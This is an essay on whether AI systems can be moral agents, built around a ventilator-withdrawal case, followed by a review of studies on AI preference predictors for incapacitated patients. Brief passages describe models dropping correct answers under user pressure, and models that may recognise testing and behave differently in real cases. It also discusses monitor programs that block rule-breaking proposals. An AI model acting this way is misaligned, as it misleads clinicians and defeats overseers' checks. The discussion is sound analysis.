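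### Understanding as a set of abilities

People can know that an act is wrong without understanding why. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but has begun to see that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes her. If the friend is right, Eleanor now knows that eating meat is wrong. But she could not explain why, and she would have to ask her friend again about oysters or leather shoes.

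For Hills, moral understanding is a grasp of the relation between a moral claim and the reasons why it is true. She breaks this grasp down into six abilities, which Semler quotes in *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025). Suppose that the doctors should withdraw the ventilator, and that the reason is that the woman refused this treatment while she had decisional capacity. Someone who understands this can:

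1. follow another person's explanation that the doctors should withdraw the ventilator because she refused it;
2. give that explanation in her own words;
3. work out from the refusal that the doctors should withdraw it;
4. reach the right conclusion in a similar case, such as that of a man who refused ventilation years ago but asked for it last week, with full capacity;
5. name the woman's refusal as the reason, if someone tells her only that withdrawal is right;
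6. name the man's change of mind as the reason, if someone tells her only that the doctors should ventilate him.

METHAD had rough counterparts to the third and fourth abilities, because it turned ratings into recommendations, including for cases outside its training set. It had nothing like the other four. A language model can write text that seems to show all six, but Semler thinks this appearance is especially superficial for the last three. Some chatbots given the altered transfusion dilemma failed at the sixth when they justified the right treatment by citing a refusal from the original story.

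Beyond these abilities, Wallach and Shannon Vallor also require a moral agent to understand "the fabric of moral life" in an integrated and richly embodied way. Semler replies that few people understand it that deeply, since most of us rely on intuitions that we could not fit together if asked.

If moral understanding consists of abilities, then a machine that showed them in enough new cases would have it, regardless of its internal processes. John Searle's Chinese room (1980) is the usual objection to such accounts. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to one another. His written replies convince Chinese speakers outside that he knows the language, but he doesn't understand what he writes. Semler mentions a moral version in which the man looks up moral reasons and their weights, and so would respond to the reasons without understanding them.

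A defender of Hills can answer that an ordinary rulebook covers only the cases its writers foresaw, so the man would fail at the fourth and sixth abilities with an unfamiliar patient. If we stipulate that the rulebook never fails, it does seem possible that he understands nothing, but then every patient gets the right decision. Searle's example is therefore evidence about what counts as applying a principle, and gives no reason to expect mistakes. Hills's abilities are relevant to mistakes, because a hospital system will need the fourth one whenever a patient differs from those it was trained on.

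Paulina Sliwa thinks that Hills confuses having moral understanding with being able to articulate it. For Sliwa, understanding morality means knowing right from wrong, and people often know that something is wrong without being able to say much about why. An experienced nurse might know that nobody should switch off the ventilator before the son arrives, yet be unable to give a reason when a manager asks. Sliwa's view would let a system that cannot explain its verdicts count as understanding, although Semler doubts that she would extend it to something that could not reason at all. Her view would not help the doctors decide whether to trust such a system. They could judge it only by its record, and in ethics they often cannot check independently which of its past verdicts were right.

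### Acting for the right reasons

The best-known argument that machines cannot act for moral reasons comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser start from McDowell's and Dancy's view that nobody can codify moral judgment, and infer that a programmed weapon could not exercise it. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) points out that a machine might instead infer principles from many cases.

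Purves and colleagues also distinguish between empirical, moral and practical mistakes. In a hospital, a machine would make an empirical mistake if it misread a brain scan, a moral mistake if it let the price of a bed outweigh a patient's refusal, and a practical mistake if it rightly recommended withdrawing treatment but timed it badly, so that the patient died gasping. They concede that machines might make fewer empirical and practical mistakes than people.

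Their second argument concedes even more. According to *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, which rejects it, Purves and colleagues hold that deploying these weapons would be wrong even if the weapons made moral decisions just as good as human ones. The reasoning is roughly as follows:

1. To act for a reason, an agent needs something like a belief that the reason counts in favour of the act, or something like a desire that makes the reason stand out.
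2. Machines have neither beliefs nor desires.
3. So machines cannot act for the right reasons.
4. There is a strong moral objection to letting something that cannot act for the right reasons decide who lives and who dies.

Purves and colleagues support the last step with examples of two soldiers. One is a racist who joined the army to kill people of a certain race, but he obeys the laws of war and kills only legitimate targets. The other is a sociopath who cannot be moved by moral reasons. Most people would object to sending either to fight, even if he behaved just as a decent soldier would. Purves and colleagues think an autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath.

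The medical equivalent of the racist is a doctor who despises old people. He withdraws the woman's ventilator, and we can assume she wanted this, so his decision is correct. Few hospitals would want to employ him, and an obvious reason is that his next patient may be an 80-year-old who wants every available treatment. If we stipulate that he would decide that case and every later one correctly too, much of the objection disappears. The remaining objection is to his contempt for his patients, which a machine does not have.

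*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill*, a 2022 article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, develops this last point. Real soldiers probably act for the right reasons, but they might not. The article argues that, judged by reasons alone, a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reasons is preferable to real soldiers, and only ideal soldiers would be better than the weapon.

Accuracy matters as well. Philosophical Disquisitions describes a hypothetical soldier with sound moral judgment who is slow and easily confused, and so picks the wrong target 20% of the time. A machine that cannot use moral reasons picks the wrong target 5% of the time. Over a hundred attacks, the soldier would make 15 more mistakes than the machine. Someone who still prefers the soldier must think his good reasons are worth that many wrongful attacks. But Purves and colleagues allow that a machine's advantages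 could outweigh their objection if it did much better than people.

They grant that the machine's decisions may be as good as ours, so their second argument cannot show that a system without the right reasons would decide wrongly about the ventilator. The argument is about what people should let machines do, and it is much weaker against a machine that gives advice, because a doctor who takes the advice can still withdraw the ventilator out of respect for what the woman wanted.

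### Responding to reasons as moral reasons

Semler argues that existing machines do not act for moral reasons, though she does not claim that machines never could. She holds this view partly because she thinks existing machines lack beliefs, desires and intentions, and partly because they are not responsive to moral reasons. She divides this responsiveness into three abilities, and someone can have one without the others.

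The first ability is noticing morally relevant features. A robot vacuum cleaner steers round a toddler just as it steers round a chair leg, so it is sensitive to the child only by accident. The second is treating such a feature as a moral consideration for or against an act. A man who knows that causing pain is a reason against doing something, but who is poor at reading pain in people's faces, has the second ability without much of the first. The third is control, meaning that the agent can weigh the reasons and would have decided differently if the reasons had been different.

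Semler grants that chatbots have the first ability imperfectly, but her main argument concerns the second. A chatbot trained on human ratings declines to write something sexist because raters marked such text down. If the raters had preferred sexist text, it would have produced that instead. Semler compares it to a man who keeps a sexist joke to himself only because the women in the room would stop talking to him. His reason for keeping quiet is not a moral one, and she thinks all of a chatbot's reasons are like this. Even if Patrick Butlin is right that some learning systems act for reasons in a minimal sense, because they look ahead and choose what best serves their goal, the chatbot's goal is to please the raters.

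The weak step in this argument is from what training rewarded to what the trained system responds to. Parents love their children because, over many generations, that love helped to spread their ancestors' genes, but a mother who sits up with a sick child is not necessarily doing it for her genes. Similarly, rewarding a model for pleasing raters might produce a model that responds to what raters like, or one that responds to the harm that made them dislike certain answers. The two models would behave alike in training but could differ when the raters were wrong. Knowing what was rewarded is not enough to tell which kind of model training has produced.

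Semler's comparison with children offers a reply. Children also learn at first from praise and scolding, but later they reflect on moral principles and criticise what their parents taught them. She doubts that systems trained by pattern recognition and human ratings can acquire this capacity. A model that could point out that its raters had undervalued life with a disability, and explain why, would be some evidence against her, but only weak evidence if the same criticism appeared many times in the training text.

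As for control, Semler argues that a system's other training goals could compete with its moral ones. Semler is responding to the view, which some people hold, that a machine would always act on its moral judgments because it has no temptations. A hospital's model, for example, might identify the woman's refusal as decisive and still recommend another week of treatment, because its developers had trained it to avoid saying anything that could upset a user.

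Her evidence that language models lack moral understanding comes mostly from tests in 2023 and 2024. In one, models that had given correct answers often abandoned them when a user raised an invalid objection. That would matter if the woman's son argued with the hospital's model until it agreed with him. Newer models have made such findings a less useful guide to what machines can do. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, say that frontier models can identify the morally relevant features of new cases and combine them in a reasoned judgment, and that they do this more consistently across different wordings than people typically do. Semler could accept these claims about competence and still ask whether the models care about the features they identify. Many sceptics turn to feeling at this point.

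### Feeling the pull of a reason

In philosophy, a "zombie" is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. Carissa Véliz (2021) calls algorithms moral zombies. According to Semler, she argues that algorithms are not sentient, and that without sentience they cannot be autonomous or respond to moral reasons, because anyone who responds to a moral reason has to "feel the pull" of it. On this view, something that has never been in pain or afraid would treat the burden of a month in intensive care, in the ventilator case, only as a quantity to enter on METHAD's form.

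Semler accepts that people often feel this pull but denies that they need to. A doctor at the end of a night shift may go through the considerations without any emotion and still respond to a patient's directive by deciding differently than she would have without it. Feeling can also pull people in the wrong direction. A son's grief might make continuing treatment feel right even if he knew that his mother had refused it. So feeling is neither necessary for a good decision nor a reliable guide to one, though it may well be how most people decide.

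Raffaele Rodogno (2016) argues that someone who has never felt moral emotions would lack part of the concept "morally wrong". He compares this person to a blind woman with a device that identifies the colour of anything she touches. She could make most of the inferences that sighted people make about red, but he thinks she would miss its connections with moods and feelings, because these depend on what red looks like.

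If Rodogno is right, a machine without feelings could not fully mean what people mean by "it would be wrong to ignore her refusal". Semler replies that this view makes it too hard to have a concept. The blind woman can learn that people find blue calming, and even why they do. In Frank Jackson's thought experiment, Mary knows every physical fact about colour but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. Philosophers argue about whether she learns something new when she first sees a red object, but they take it for granted that she already had the concept of red. People also don't need to lose a parent to have the concept of grief. Semler does not deny that someone who has lost a parent may know more about grief, but she thinks that reasoning about grief does not require this extra knowledge.

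A related view is that moral understanding depends on empathy. Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, the ability to tell what someone else is thinking or feeling, from affective empathy, the sharing of that feeling. Elisa Aaltola argues that moral agency requires the affective kind. She notes that psychopaths tend to be good at the cognitive kind and poor at the affective kind, while autistic people tend to show the opposite pattern. Jeanette Kennett describes autistic people as lacking empathy but able to deliberate morally, and concludes that moral agency does not require empathy. Aaltola and Kennett disagree partly because they describe autism differently.

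Affective empathy would be of limited help in decisions about the woman anyway. None of her doctors has been an unconscious 80-year-old on a ventilator, so they have worked out what they know about her situation from other people's reports and from milder experiences of their own. Semler similarly argues that a person who has only been sad does not understand a depressed friend by remembering her own sadness, and that the friend might resent the comparison.

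In *Why Machines Cannot Be Moral* (2021), Sparrow draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita to make a different kind of objection. He argues that a moral dilemma is a problem for the particular person who faces it, not just for anyone in that situation. He also thinks that the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of the person who makes it. If the daughter's aunt, who once agreed to have her own husband's ventilator withdrawn, says "You can let her go", the words may carry a force for the daughter that they would not have on a screen.

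People almost certainly do take moral advice in this way. But the aunt may be wrong about what the woman wanted, and a machine with no life history may be right. Sparrow's argument concerns what it takes to have a moral problem and to speak with authority about other people's. It implies that a machine could offer only an imitation of ethics, but it doesn't establish how often that imitation would recommend the right treatment.

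### What psychopaths can judge

People with psychopathy show little remorse or concern for others' distress, so they offer some evidence about whether moral judgment depends on feeling. If they cannot tell right from wrong, they may lack the feelings needed to do so. If they can, at least some moral judgments need less feeling than Véliz or Aaltola might suppose.

Much of the research uses a task that psychologists devised for children. The experimenter describes a misdeed and asks whether it would be acceptable if someone in authority allowed it. As *Psychopaths and blame* explains, children as young as three can separate conventional rules from moral ones. They say that talking in class is fine if the teacher permits it, but that hitting is wrong whatever the teacher says. In a small sample, the psychologist James Blair found that psychopaths did not reliably make this distinction. Surprisingly,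 they tended to say that no misdeed was acceptable, whoever allowed it. Some researchers attributed the result to a lack of empathy. They argued that psychopaths could not see what set hitting apart from talking in class because the suffering of victims meant nothing special to them.

A simpler explanation is that a prisoner who hopes to make a good impression might call everything seriously wrong, even if he can tell moral wrongs from conventional ones. In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) designed a version of the task in which nobody could do well by condemning every misdeed equally. They asked 109 imprisoned offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy, and a comparison group of healthy people outside prison, to sort misdeeds into moral and conventional ones. On a list with eight of each, for example, a man who called everything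 a moral wrong would get only half of them right.

The offenders' total psychopathy scores did not predict their performance, but some components of the score did, along with other variables. The study therefore undermines the claim that psychopaths in general cannot recognise moral wrongs, but it does not rule out that one of psychopathy's component traits causes some difficulty.

Other results are mixed. *The Association Between Callous–Unemotional Traits, Externalizing Problems, and Gender* discusses Blair's finding alongside a study by Cima and colleagues, in which psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas the same way as other offenders and healthy people. Cima and colleagues suggested that psychopaths know what society considers right and wrong but do not act on it. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an attempt to test this idea by asking some American online workers whether they personally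 found an action acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggest that people with more psychopathic traits differ both in their own standards and in their understanding of what society thinks.

*Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* offers an explanation for some of the conflict. It points out that the usual dilemmas test abstract principles, which a person might apply by reasoning about the words alone. When the study separated judgments about causing physical harm from judgments about causing emotional distress, psychopathic traits did make a difference. In the hospital, a system that reasons only from words might handle the woman's refusal well and still underestimate how frightening it would be for her to wake up during a failed withdrawal.

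This evidence bears on machines only indirectly. Psychopaths feel some emotions less strongly than other people, but they do feel pain, anger and pleasure, and they grew up among people who reacted to cruelty with horror. We cannot infer from their performance how something with no feelings would do. A language model has also learned from an enormous amount of writing by people with feelings, so its answers may depend on human emotion even if it has none.

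Success on these tasks is also weak evidence of moral understanding. According to Semler, language models can already tell moral violations from conventional ones using statistical patterns, though she thinks they have no moral understanding. If she is right, passing the test does not show that a psychopath has moral understanding either. She adds that few studies have included clinical psychopaths and that nobody knows whether psychopaths believe the moral judgments they report.

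The evidence weakens the argument that a system without affective empathy must misclassify wrongs, because many offenders with little affective empathy apparently don't misclassify them. These offenders' more obvious problem is that they can judge an act to be wrong and commit it anyway. METHAD had no desires that could lead it to do that, and the main risk with a system that only gives advice is bad judgment.

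### Agency without consciousness

Himma's requirement is broader than Véliz's, because he thinks free choice, deliberation and the understanding of moral rules all presuppose consciousness. He adds that praise and blame are rational responses only to a being that can experience states such as pride and shame, so censuring a machine without experiences would make no sense, however well it calculated.

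Semler's case against him rests on going through the capacities one at a time and asking whether each needs phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be in the state in question:

- **Action.** People often drive without being aware of every turn of the wheel, yet turning the wheel is still something they do. Someone who packs her passport for a trip to Zurich is acting on the belief that Switzerland is a country, and there is nothing it is like to hold that belief.
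- **Moral concepts.** People apply the concept of pain to others without feeling the others' pain. Concepts such as freedom and equality seem to have even less to do with experience.
- **Responsiveness to reasons.** Someone can learn from a written description that an act would violate a patient's rights, count this against the act and refrain from it, all without any accompanying feeling.
- **Moral understanding.** The feeling of understanding is unreliable, as any student who has left an exam full of confidence and failed it will know. Teachers find out whether students understand by asking them to explain and apply what they have learned.

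She then considers whether a being with all these capacities would need consciousness to use them, for example to motivate it. She thinks it wouldn't, because people sometimes do the right thing out of habit, or because it is right, without expecting to feel better for it.

Himma's supporters can object that these examples all come from people who are conscious at other times. Perhaps the belief about Switzerland counts as a belief only because it belongs to someone who can also think about Switzerland consciously. Similarly, any one banknote might be a forgery, but they could not all be, because a forgery copies something genuine. Semler's better argument is that the main theories define belief without mentioning experience, using instead internal representations, patterns of behaviour, or the way a state interacts with perception and other states. A machine without consciousness could in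 principle meet any of these definitions. The theories are in dispute, but Himma still needs an argument for including experience.

Responding to Himma's point about praise and blame, Semler accepts that some forms of responsibility may require feeling, particularly punishment that is supposed to be bad for the person who receives it. She also thinks that consciousness makes people more trustworthy, because someone who will feel guilty has a reason to behave, and that friendship may be impossible without consciousness. These roles are important, but she does not count them among the conditions for being a moral agent.

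Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders go much further than Semler in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They call something an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an immediate outside cause, and can change its operating rules in response to experience. It is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. Neither definition mentions beliefs, desires or experiences. One of their examples is a future hospital thermostat that monitors patients' well-being as well as the temperature and adjusts the heating accordingly. They would call this device a moral agent, but not responsible in the way a person is. If it harmed patients, people could modify or disconnect it.

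On this account, a system that controlled the woman's ventilator and learned from its results would easily qualify as a moral agent, and so would one that learned to switch off every ventilator at midnight. Floridi and Sanders's definition is useful for identifying which machines to watch and correct, but meeting it is no evidence that a machine applies principles well, or at all. Semler considers accounts of this kind highly revisionary and does not think her own argument supports them. She keeps the usual demanding conditions for moral agency and removes only consciousness.

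So Himma, Semler, and Floridi and Sanders could agree about every recommendation a system made and still disagree about whether it was a moral agent. Himma's argument would bear on whether the recommendations were correct only if getting them right required something that only consciousness could provide, such as awareness of suffering that the written record leaves out. That may be true of particular systems. A nurse who winces at a patient's face has noticed something that a program reading only the notes will miss. But a camera and a model trained on faces might detect it too, and experiments would be needed to find out how well.

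### Applying principles and acting from them

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar separate applying a principle from being committed to it. They ask whether AI systems could be persons in the sense John Rawls uses in *Political Liberalism*. For Rawls, a full member of society needs two "moral powers", a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity for a conception of the good. The first is the capacity to understand principles of justice, apply them, and act from them and not merely in accordance with them.

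On their reading, understanding the principles means knowing what they require and knowing the general facts about people and institutions that justify them. Rawls expected every citizen to learn this at school, so it cannot require much philosophical depth. Applying the principles means using this knowledge to judge particular cases, such as whether a proposed law would violate a group's basic liberties. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar regard both as cognitive capacities and see no reason why either should need sentience. In a hospital, understanding would include knowing that doctors should respect a competent refusal and that patients usually know better than strangers what makes their lives worth living. Applying the principles would include judging whether the woman's refusal covers a 10% chance of survival. This is hard to judge because it depends on her words and values, and having experiences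 of one's own does not obviously resolve that difficulty.

Acting from a principle also requires the right motivation, and a requirement of sentience seems more plausible here. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue, however, that what the motivation feels like doesn't matter. They point out that Rawls wanted it because he worried about citizens who obey just rules while it suits them and stop when the balance of power changes. Preventing that requires a commitment that holds when circumstances change. A doctor who respects refusals only while the hospital's lawyers are watching lacks this commitment. A machine would have it if it kept giving refusals their proper weight when beds were scarce, when the family was rich and when nobody was checking.

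They add that people cannot verify this commitment even in themselves. Kant thought nobody can be certain of having acted from duty, since a hidden selfish motive may always have played a part. Machines may be easier to examine. Researchers can test the same system on thousands of variations of a situation, changing whether acting on the principle serves its other goals. They can also alter the activity inside the network to see which considerations affect its conclusion, though this science is young.

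This account of commitment explains why people want others to act from principles, but it may leave out part of what acting from them is. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest that a separate monitoring program, which blocks any proposal that breaks the rules, could help do for a machine what motives do for people. Suppose a habitual thief has a companion who always catches his hand before it reaches anyone's pocket. The pair can be relied on never to steal, but the thief is not honest. Similarly, a system that kept proposing to override refusals and was always blocked would give the woman's doctors correct recommendations without acting for the principle's reasons.

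The objection applies less to a system in which the refusal itself produces the recommendation. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar put the burden of proof there on anyone who thinks the missing feeling still matters. They do not believe that current systems have either of Rawls's moral powers, and they do not expect later ones to acquire them unless developers deliberately build them in. They also acknowledge that a sophisticated system may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently when the case is real, so its good behaviour in a thousand trial runs might not carry over to the woman on the ventilator.

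## Deciding about life support for patients who cannot speak for themselves

A system that helps with only part of a clinical decision may not need to act from a principle. To decide about the ventilator, people have to estimate the woman's prognosis, establish whether she has decisional capacity, find out what she wanted, judge whether those wishes fit her situation, settle the disagreement between her children, and choose. Some of this work is prediction, some is interpretation, and some is moral judgment. A machine without moral reasoning capacities might therefore be useful for one of these tasks and useless for another.

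### The tasks within the decision

Estimating the prognosis is mostly prediction. A program that has learned from thousands of patients' records might estimate the woman's chance of survival better than her doctors can. But the records could mislead it. If doctors usually withdrew ventilators from patients like her, the program will learn that such patients die, even if some could have survived with continued treatment. And anyone who classes the likely outcome as "severe disability" is already starting to judge what kind of life it would be.

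According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, between a quarter and a third of hospitalised adults lack capacity when an important decision is due. An unconscious woman clearly lacks it, but confused patients are harder to judge. Doctors can measure how much a confused patient remembers and understands, but deciding how much is enough is a moral judgment. A strict standard takes decisions away from people who could have made them, while a lax one lets people die of choices they did not understand. Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment*, compared language models with interdisciplinary medical boards and treated the boards' recommendations as the right answers, so a model could do well only by applying the same standard as the boards.

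Finding out what the woman wanted partly means searching her records. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) lists extracting preferences from records among the current uses of AI in planning future care, along with predicting when a patient is due for such planning and guiding people through conversations about their values. But records are often wrong. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the orders in patients' files matched the wishes they had expressed only 30.2% of the time. If the woman left no usable record, finding out what she wanted means predicting what she would have said.

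Judging whether her directive applies when she has a 10% chance of survival requires interpretation. A program could collect evidence about what she meant by "no hope of recovery", such as what she said when a friend had a stroke, but someone still has to interpret the phrase using that evidence.

Her children may disagree about a fact. If the daughter says their mother dreaded depending on other people, and the son says she had stopped minding, better evidence might settle the matter. But they may agree that she would have refused the ventilator, and the son may think the doctors should continue anyway. In that case he rejects the standard of substituted judgment, and more evidence about his mother's wishes would not resolve their disagreement.

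The final choice also needs a moral premise, even if everyone agrees about the facts. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into two elements. The first is a counterfactual question about what the patient would have decided in these circumstances if she had been able to. The second is the moral claim that the right decision is the one she would have made. A program may be able to answer the question, but its answer gives the doctors a reason to act only if they accept the moral claim.

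METHAD relied on its user for most of the earlier tasks and then made a recommendation. Preference predictors instead estimate which treatment an incapacitated patient would have wanted, and people decide what to do.

### How often relatives guess right

The case for preference predictors begins with how often surrogates are wrong about what patients want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises a 2006 review that combined 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Each patient said whether they would want treatments such as ventilation or resuscitation in imagined situations, and the surrogate separately guessed the patient's answers. One scenario described a patient who had been in a coma for months after a stroke, was unlikely to wake up, and could not breathe without a machine, and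 the question was whether doctors should try to revive this patient if their heart stopped.

Across 151 scenarios and 19,526 pairs of answers, surrogates correctly predicted what patients would want about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than next of kin assigned by law, and several studies found that doctors did worse than either.

Newer figures are similar. In *I Wish I Knew*, a study of 667 Swiss adults over 50, people correctly identified an average of 1.9 of their partner's 3 treatment preferences, or 63%, and 5.1 of 11 general end-of-life preferences. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports a median of 71% across studies and a range of 33% to 100%.

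It is less clear whether talking about these matters beforehand helps. Shalowitz and colleagues report that prior discussion did not improve surrogates' guesses, but the dementia review includes a 1994 study by Sulmasy and colleagues in which it was associated with considerably higher accuracy.

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes surrogates as only slightly better than chance at predicting what patients want when it is unclear which treatment is medically best. That description may be fairer than it sounds, because if most patients want the same thing, a stranger who always gives the popular answer will do much better than a coin toss, which would be right only 50% of the time.

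*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a 2013 study, asked 200 patients whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and asked their surrogates to predict the answers. The surrogates were right 96% of the time, but 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so guessing "yes" for everyone would have been right 97.5% of the time. The study also reports kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was only 0.18 for this scenario and −0.02 for one about joining a drug trial.

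All these studies rely on imagined situations, because an unconscious patient cannot confirm whether a surrogate guessed her wishes correctly. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that surrogates do worse in reality, when they are frightened and grieving. But real surrogates usually have time to talk to doctors and other relatives, and some will remember things that a questionnaire would not have brought to mind.

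### Predicting from people like the patient

Shalowitz and colleagues proposed that a computer could predict a patient's wishes from those of similar people. A doctor would enter the patient's condition and characteristics such as age, sex, education and ancestry. If the program found that 90% of similar people would refuse antibiotics for pneumonia in advanced Alzheimer's disease, the doctor would have strong evidence that this patient would refuse them too.

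Nobody had collected such detailed data, so the team tested a single rule for all patients. It predicted that people want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and not otherwise. The rule came from American surveys. In one, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery.

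Shalowitz and colleagues then tested the rule on the sufficiently detailed scenarios from the earlier studies. The one-line rule did as well as surrogates who knew the patients personally. It was right in 78.5% of cases, and they were right in 78.4%. Both figures are above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier.

The rule is less impressive when we apply it to the woman on the ventilator. Suppose again that one in five survivors with her injuries regain speech, and that those who do can also reason and remember. Her chance of such a recovery is 2%, so the rule predicts that she would want the ventilator. But many of the test scenarios described the prognosis only in words, and for those the team had the rule predict a refusal whenever the wording was negative. The rule therefore predicts that she would accept treatment if her doctor enters "2%" but refuse it if he enters "recovery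 is unlikely".

It may also define an acceptable life differently than she would. The review of very old patients cites a survey in which most seriously ill people said they would not choose treatment if they would survive with severe physical or mental impairment. In another study, most said that needing a breathing tube to live, or needing care from others, would be as bad as death or worse.

Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the proposal in 2014 under the name "patient preference predictor". As Earp and colleagues describe it, researchers would survey a large random sample of the population about which treatments they would want in various situations, and record characteristics such as age, gender and insurance status. An algorithm would learn how these characteristics relate to treatment preferences and use this to predict the preferences of patients who had never taken part in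 the survey.

The first tested version that used machine learning came eleven years later. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Georg Starke and colleagues used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of ageing. They built three models to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One used demographic data, another used information likely to be in hospitals' electronic records, and the third added richer information about the person's own preferences. They tested the models by cross-validation, which means training on four fifths of the data, predicting the remaining fifth, and repeating this until every fifth has been predicted.

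All three models did better than the participants' own partners, and the best accuracy was 70.6%. This is a real result on a question doctors often face, but it covers only one question with two possible answers. Judging how much the models learned also requires knowing what share of participants wanted resuscitation. If 65% did, a program that always predicted "yes" would be right 65% of the time.

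Such a model learns from people's answers, which may be mistaken, and even perfect predictions would reproduce those mistakes. Clément Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, who studied 1,469 people from the same Swiss survey, point out that people often know little about how many patients survive resuscitation. Someone who thinks resuscitation nearly always works may ask for it, then regret the request on learning the true survival rate.

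### Predicting from the patient's own words

Earp and colleagues wanted predictions that reflected the individual, so they proposed a personalised version. Developers would fine-tune a language model on text written by or about one patient. Their list of possible sources includes:

- emails, blog posts and social media posts, along with treatment decisions in health records and transcripts of conversations with doctors;
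- answers the patient gave to questions about imagined treatments while she still had capacity;
- her choices in specially designed experiments, perhaps in the form of a game, that make people trade one value against another;
- what relatives and friends say about her likely wishes after she loses capacity.

Developers could give more weight to the medically relevant sources by training the model on them more times. The finished system would predict which treatment the patient wanted, how certain she was, and how she wanted others to decide, such as whether her family should make the final decision.

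In 2024 nobody had built such a system for medical decisions, and the evidence that one would work came from other areas. Language models could predict people's film ratings and survey answers, and one model trained on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's writings gave answers to new questions that were convincingly similar to his. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) say they are still working on a detailed prototype. They cite a study in which a model personalised with interviews predicted a wide range of attitudes and preferences with about 85% accuracy. They expect such models to predict medical preferences too, but accept that only experiments can show whether they do.

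*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* questions that expectation, drawing on an argument by the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin. Writing text that resembles the woman's is a different task from predicting what she would choose. If she had discussed ventilators in her emails, the model could repeat what she said, but her children might find the same email with an ordinary search. If she had written only about her garden and her grandchildren, the model would have much weaker evidence of what she would choose.

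In *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, Starke and his colleague Ralf Jox worried that a model in such a case might default to the most common view in its original training text, which could be the opposite of the patient's. Earp and colleagues replied in 2026 that developers can adjust how strongly fine-tuning overrides the earlier training. They also noted that Starke and Jox had since helped to build a predictor themselves.

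What people write in public may also mislead. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* describes a hypothetical mother whose posts present her as happy because she liked to appear that way to her friends. Her family may have watched her quality of life decline in ways the posts don't show, and they believe she would not want her present treatment. A predictor trained on the posts might predict that she would want it. It would help if the system cited its evidence. In an example from Earp and colleagues, a predictor cites an email in which the patient said he would never want to live like a friend's father, who could not communicate after a stroke. His relatives could read the email and judge how seriously he had meant it.

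Other teams have used language models without fine-tuning them on a patient's writings. *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations*, by Nolan, Balch and colleagues, tested whether a model could take account of patients' values in 50 simulated intensive care cases. The University of Miami's *Putting AI to the Test* describes a study in which researchers gave five chatbots three scenarios, including one about withdrawing care and one in which a chatbot served as a patient's surrogate. The researchers judged the chatbots valuable but incapable of making independent ethical decisions.

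*Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025) reports that no predictor has entered routine hospital use, although researchers have discussed the idea for 18 years. In an Ars Technica feature, *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live*, Belanger (2025) also found no hospital that had deployed an AI surrogate. She describes a project at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, where Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad was working with data from past patients. He was aiming for about two-thirds accuracy, which is roughly how accurate human surrogates are.

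### Supplying evidence without moral reasoning

In September 2024, *JAMA Internal Medicine* published *Can Artificial Intelligence Speak for Incapacitated Patients at the End of Life?*, a short article by three doctors (Brender, Smith and Block, 2024). It provoked letters to the journal and some ridicule elsewhere. *Medical Science Shouldn't Platform Automating End-of-Life Care*, a newsletter post, called it a view from deep inside the hype.

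In an unpublished version from 2019, the doctors had themselves argued against using AI for decisions that depend on a patient's preferences "because computers are not moral agents". They mentioned this version at the start of their reply to the letters, *Should Artificial Intelligence Provide Input in End-of-Life Decision-Making?* They still agreed with one of the letters, by Pratt and colleagues, that the main question is whether people should use AI in this way, not whether they could.

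The 2019 argument needs another premise, namely that only a moral agent should contribute to such a decision. That is too strong. A heart monitor contributes to decisions about life support, and so does a search program that finds a missing directive. Defenders of predictors can argue that a predictor contributes in the same way:

1. Under substituted judgment, doctors should do what the patient would have chosen.
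2. What she would have chosen is a fact about her, even if it is hard to discover.
3. A system can estimate that fact from evidence without grasping why her choice deserves respect.
4. People who do grasp this can then take the estimate into account.
5. So the system itself does not need moral reasoning capacities.

In their 2026 article, Earp and colleagues defend the third step. Suppose a family knows that Grandpa would refuse treatment in a coma if his chance of full recovery were below 25%. They can respect his wish without knowing his reasons. In 2024 they made a similar point about surrogates. If a daughter accurately repeats what her mother told her last week, nobody objects that she never understood why her mother felt that way. Understanding someone's reasons may sometimes make a prediction more accurate, but researchers can test that by counting correct predictions.

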